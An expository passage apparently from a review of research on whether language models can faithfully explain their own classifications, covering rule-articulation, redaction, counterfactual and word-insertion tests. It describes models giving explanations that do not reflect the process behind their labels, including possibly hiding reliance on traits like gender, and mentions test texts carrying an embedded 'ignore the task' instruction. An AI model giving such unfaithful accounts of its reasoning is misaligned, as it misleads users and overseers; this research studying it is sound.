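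Defenders of these methods can cite interventions that work on ordinary text. Disabling a few heads removed most of the effect of the actors' names and hardly changed the accuracy on reviews with their original names. An entirely mistaken account would be unlikely to produce such a specific result. Researchers can look for what the account left out by studying the remaining six-point loss, most of which is on negative reviews with the Good actor's name.

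## Can a language model state the rule by which it classifies?

A user can prompt a general language model to classify a review, then ask which rule it followed or which words decided the label. This takes only one more prompt and gives an answer in plain words, whereas tracing a word rule through a transformer takes a lot of work. But the answer is just another output of the network, and the process that produced it may have little to do with the process that produced the label. A stated rule therefore needs testing as much as one extracted from the network.

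### Asking for rules that the researchers know

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduces ArticulateRules, a dataset for testing whether models can state rules that they demonstrably follow. Each text is a string of five words or digits, and a simple rule determines whether its label is "True" or "False". There are 29 kinds of rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", "does not start with the word 'pig'" and "the words are in alphabetical order". The model sees labelled examples and labels a new text. In a separate prompt, also with labelled examples, it either chooses between two descriptions of the rule, only one of which fits the examples, or states the rule in its own words.

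A wrong statement of the rule counts against the model only if the model actually follows that rule. Sherburn and colleagues therefore also tested the model's labels on texts that they had altered in 15 ways, for example by misspelling the key word, writing it in capitals or splitting it with a space. Some texts contained an instruction to ignore the task and answer "True". These alterations can distinguish rules that give the same labels on ordinary texts, such as a rule that counts "DOG" as "dog" and one that doesn't. The researchers acknowledge that no such test can exclude every odd alternative, since a model could be following "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'" rather than "contains 'lizard'".

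The table shows accuracy in percent for four sizes of GPT-3 (Ada is the smallest, and "GPT-3" is the full model) and for GPT-4. Each row covers the three rules its model applied best to ordinary texts, so the rules may differ between rows.

| Model | Labels, ordinary texts | Labels, altered texts | Rule, two options | Rule, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 95.8 | 82.2 | 51.0 | 0 |
| Babbage | 91.7 | 72.6 | 51.0 | 0 |
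| Curie | 93.8 | 76.1 | 43.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3 | 99.0 | 89.8 | 44.8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93.1 | 100 | 71.9 |

Only GPT-4 did better than guessing when choosing between two options. The failures of the three smallest models are weak evidence, because those models, when labeling altered texts, often broke the rule they were supposed to state. GPT-3's failure is more informative, because the model followed its rules on about 90% of altered texts but could almost never state them.

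The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on labelled texts, both ordinary and altered, until it followed ten of the rules on at least 92% of new texts of either type. This figure covers only alterations used in training. When they left one of the three most effective alterations out of training and tested the model on it, accuracy exceeded 90% for three, six or all ten rules, depending on which alteration they left out. It is therefore less certain what the model was following for several of the rules.

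In 200 attempts, this model never correctly stated any of the ten rules in its own words. Sherburn and colleagues then trained it on correct statements of all the rules but one and tested it on that one. The table shows the results for six rules, in percent.

| Rule | Two options, before | Two options, after | Own words, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a given word | 59.7 | 95.2 | 5 |
| Contains a given word and a digit | 68.2 | 76.0 | 15 |
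| Contains two given words in sorted order | 81.1 | 49.6 | 40 |
| Starts with a given word | 32.4 | 74.1 | 0 |
| Does not contain a given word | 16.5 | 91.7 | 0 |
| Does not start with a given word | 8.3 | 72.9 | 0 |

With two options, guessing would score about 50%, so 8.3% is as far from chance as 91.7%. The model consistently picked the wrong description, perhaps because it favored descriptions without "not". A multiple-choice score can therefore depend as much on how the options are worded as on whether the model can identify the rule.

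In its free-form answers, the model often named the right word but stated the wrong rule. When the rule was that the text does not contain "suffix", the model wrote that the text contains "suffix" and a word starting with "s". This answer would have passed a test that required only the decisive word.

Sherburn and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training GPT-3 on labels may simply have added a linear classifier that turns its last hidden state into "True" or "False", and that the model would have no way to report what this classifier does. This could explain why GPT-3 had no access to its own rule, but not why it failed to work out the rule from the 32 labelled examples in the prompt. The researchers found that 16 examples were enough for a person to work out even the hardest rules. GPT-3 was probably bad at describing patterns in general, since it scored only 7.3% on its best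 rules before this training.

Most of these experiments date from before July 2023, and the models are now several generations old. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 suggests that current models would do better, but the examples in the prompt would make a higher score hard to interpret.

### Working out a rule from the labels

A model that states its rule correctly may have inferred it from the labelled examples, as an outsider would. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well an outsider can do this in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. One model labels texts by a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model sees only the texts and labels, and writes a prompt intended to reproduce the labels. The first model then applies this prompt to new texts, and the researchers measure how much the resulting labels reveal about the original ones.

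They tried 1,270 concepts on pairs of models of different sizes. For 321 concepts, recovery levelled off at or above a threshold set by simple planted rules, and for 884 it was still improving with larger models. For the other 65, many of which concern identity or social groups, it levelled off below the threshold.

The recovered rules can be rough. In one comparison across 55 concepts, the new labels carried an average of 0.052 bits of information about the original ones. If both labels are equally common, that corresponds to about 63% agreement, compared with 50% for guessing. The second model had no access to the first model's hidden states, so anything it recovered came from the labels.

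One control for ArticulateRules would be to give a different model the same examples. If the second model states the rule just as often, the first model's success is not evidence that it can report on itself. If the first model learned the rule in training, one could also leave the examples out of the prompt, so that it could not infer the rule from them.

A model's failure to state a rule also doesn't settle whether it uses one. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found that some models learn logical rules from examples about as well as people do. The paper notes that high accuracy doesn't establish that a model uses such a rule, but that a model might use one without being able to put it into words, as people sometimes do.

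### Redacting the words that the model names

For ordinary reviews, nobody knows the rule in advance, but the model's answer can still be checked against its own later behaviour. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, introduced three such self-consistency checks for language models' explanations of themselves:

- The model lists the words without which nobody could determine the label. A program replaces them with "[REDACTED]", and the model classifies the result.
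- The model redacts the important words itself and then classifies the redacted text.
- The model edits the text as little as possible so that its label would change, and then classifies the edited text. Such an edit is called a counterfactual.

The first two explanations pass if the model can no longer classify the text, so the prompt allows the answer "unknown". A counterfactual passes if the label changes as requested. In one example, Llama 2 rejected a job applicant with a bachelor's degree in biology. When asked for an edit that would reverse the decision, it changed the degree to computer science and then accepted the edited application. The model has to classify the edited text in a new session, because otherwise it might change its answer only to match the earlier request.

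Madsen and colleagues tested five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on film reviews and three other tasks. No type of explanation was reliable across all models and tasks. On the film reviews, counterfactuals worked best for Llama 2, lists of words for Mistral and redaction for the larger Falcon model. The largest Llama 2 model wrote faithful counterfactuals only for the film reviews and faithful lists of words only for two of the other tasks. Rewording the prompts made little difference to that model's results.

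A model can easily pass the redaction checks if it may name any number of words, since nobody can classify a completely redacted text. A model may also answer "unknown" just because it sees redaction marks, which can distort the results as other gaps in a text do. The checks therefore need to limit the number of words the model may name and compare redacting those words with redacting the same number of random ones.

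In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) limited GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B to naming the one to five most important words. They then masked these words and asked the same model to fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment. With three words, GPT-4o's label changed for 93% of Amazon reviews, which average 11 words, but for only 44% of IMDB reviews, which average 213. For Llama-3-70B, the figures were 96% and 65%. When the models first wrote a counterfactual and used it to choose the words, the IMDB figures rose to 46% for GPT-4o and to 70% or 71% for Llama-3-70B. Each dataset had only 100 reviews, so these gains could be due to chance.

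The high scores on short reviews are weak evidence that the words mattered. A model that is allowed to put a short phrase into each of three gaps can reverse most 11-word reviews, whichever words are missing. In "good script", for example, masking the neutral word "script" leaves room for "good for nothing". Without results for randomly chosen words, we can't tell how much of the 93% depends on the model's choice of words.

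### Inserting a word and reading the explanation

Atanasova and others proposed a test in 2023 that adds a word instead of removing one. If the new word changes the label but the model's explanation of the new label doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out something that mattered. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, ran this kind of test on 75 models, using common-sense questions and pairs of sentences. In one pair, a man is sweeping the ground near a building, and the task is to decide whether the text implies that he is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B was 99.8% confident that the text leaves this open. When the word "greyish" was added to describe the building, the model became 93.8% confident that the text does imply it. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the colour.

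A model could always pass the original test by repeating the whole input in its explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore check whether explanations more often mention inserted words that change the label than inserted words that don't. Suppose a model mentions 75% of the words that change its label and 20% of the others. The correlation between whether a word is mentioned and whether it changes the label is 0.55 if half of all insertions change the label, but only 0.19 if 2% do, even though the model's explanations are equally good in both cases. This matters in practice because only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's label on one dataset.

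Their preferred score, F-AUROC, avoids the problem by using only the two percentages. In the example, it is (1 + 0.75 − 0.20)/2, or about 0.78. A model whose mentions are unrelated to the effects scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The full version combines explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive".

Within each model family, larger models scored higher, and every measure of faithfulness rose with accuracy on the task. This is good evidence that larger models leave out fewer of the words that influence them, at least on tasks like these. But mentioning a word is a weak form of explanation, because the model doesn't have to state how the word affected its answer. Siegel and colleagues also warn that on common-sense questions, an accurate model's real reasons are probably ones people would approve of, so a plausible explanation will often be faithful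 too. The trend may not hold when a model relies on something it has learned not to mention, such as an applicant's gender.

### Asking the model to reverse its own label

Larger models are also better at counterfactuals. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and sentence pairs. Model size correlated at 0.87 with the share of a model's edits that changed its own label, and each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to that share. The edits mostly stayed close to the original text, so the larger models didn't succeed just by rewriting everything.

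Kalyvas and colleagues also compared the edits with passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. Larger models concentrated more of their changes on these passages. Asking a model to identify its reasons before editing also concentrated its changes there and made the edits smaller, but a smaller share of the edits changed the label. The explanations became more plausible but less faithful, and a reader who saw only the edits would probably have judged them better.

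Changing a label doesn't require much self-knowledge, however. Someone who knew nothing about the classifier would still replace "awful" to make "good cast, awful script" positive. Madsen and colleagues accept that a model could pass their checks by imitating people well enough when classifying and editing. One could test this by having a different model of similar ability write the edits. If those edits changed the label equally often, the high scores of large models would show that they write well and classify sensibly, not that they know their own decision process.

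### Training models to name the words that matter

If deleting words can show which ones matter, developers can use the results to train a model to explain itself. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka did this with two versions of Tulu-2, an older model based on Llama 2, in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025). For each training text, they redacted one word at a time and found the word whose removal most lowered the probability of the predicted label. They then trained the models to name this word, to redact it or to replace it with a word that favours another label.

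The table shows the percentage of cases in which a one-word explanation changed the label, before and after training. Each row is a separately trained version of the larger model, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Explanation | Tweet sentiment, before / after | Sentence pairs, before / after | News topics, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0 / 25.5 | 17.7 / 29.9 | 18.5 / 28.1 |
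| Redact the word | 11.0 / 20.4 | 31.7 / 30.6 | 14.9 / 26.5 |
| Change the word | 30.3 / 59.5 | 24.3 / 19.2 | 4.9 / 41.7 |

Seven of the nine scores rose. Training the model only on the correct labels had little effect or made the explanations worse, so the improvement came from the explanations in the training data.

The scores after training are low largely because many labels don't depend on any single word. On a sample of training tweets, redacting the most influential word changed the label only 30.4% of the time, and with two labels no other single word should do better. A model that scores 25.5% by naming words is therefore close to the highest score this test allows.

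After learning to name words for tweets, the model did better on sentence pairs (by 7.2 percentage points) and news topics (by 4.4), although it had seen no explanations for those tasks. It also got better at redacting and changing words in tweets. The versions trained to redact or change words did not reliably improve on new tasks. When Doi and colleagues allowed explanations of several words, only the version trained to name words did consistently better than the original model at every length from one to five.

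The words named in the trained model's successful explanations varied with the kind of text. They were often "not", "hate" and "love" for tweets, but "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for news. Doi and colleagues take this as a sign of a more general ability to explain its predictions. The model could also have learned which words usually matter in each kind of text, which would be useful but would not be self-knowledge. Training it on the influential words of a different model would help to distinguish these possibilities. If that raised its scores just as much, the improvement would not require any knowledge specific to the model itself.

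### Comparing the stated rule with the computation

Passing these tests is evidence that the words the model named affect its output, which is often what users need to know. For example, a rejected applicant wants to know which line of the application made the difference, and an edit that reverses the decision shows this directly, however the model produced the edit.

But passing the tests doesn't show that an explanation describes the classifier's mechanism. The explanation "'not' reverses 'good'" would pass the tests for both the toy classifier and its twin with stored phrases, although it is wrong about the twin. Even if a language model does compute the reversal, its explanation may not be based on that computation, since the model could have learned what "not" does from grammar books.

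Sherburn and colleagues propose looking inside the model for the rule and checking whether the same components contribute to both the labels and the stated rule. They left this to future work, and their study, like the redaction, insertion and counterfactual studies above, compares only outputs. Finding shared components would not be enough to show that the model states the rule it used to classify, because both tasks start from the same examples. A component that tracks how often "lizard" occurs would help with both tasks even if the model inferred the rule anew when asked to state it.

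Swapping internal states between prompts, as in the patching experiments on transformers, would be more conclusive. Suppose the examples in one prompt fit the rule "contains 'lizard'" and those in another fit "starts with 'lizard'". The text "pig lizard dog cat frog" is "True" under the first rule and "False" under the second. A researcher would look for a state that changes the label from "True" to "False" when copied from the second prompt into the first, then make the same swap while the model states its rule. If the stated rule also changes to "starts with 'lizard'", the label and the statement depend on the same state. If only the label changes, the statement probably depends on something else.
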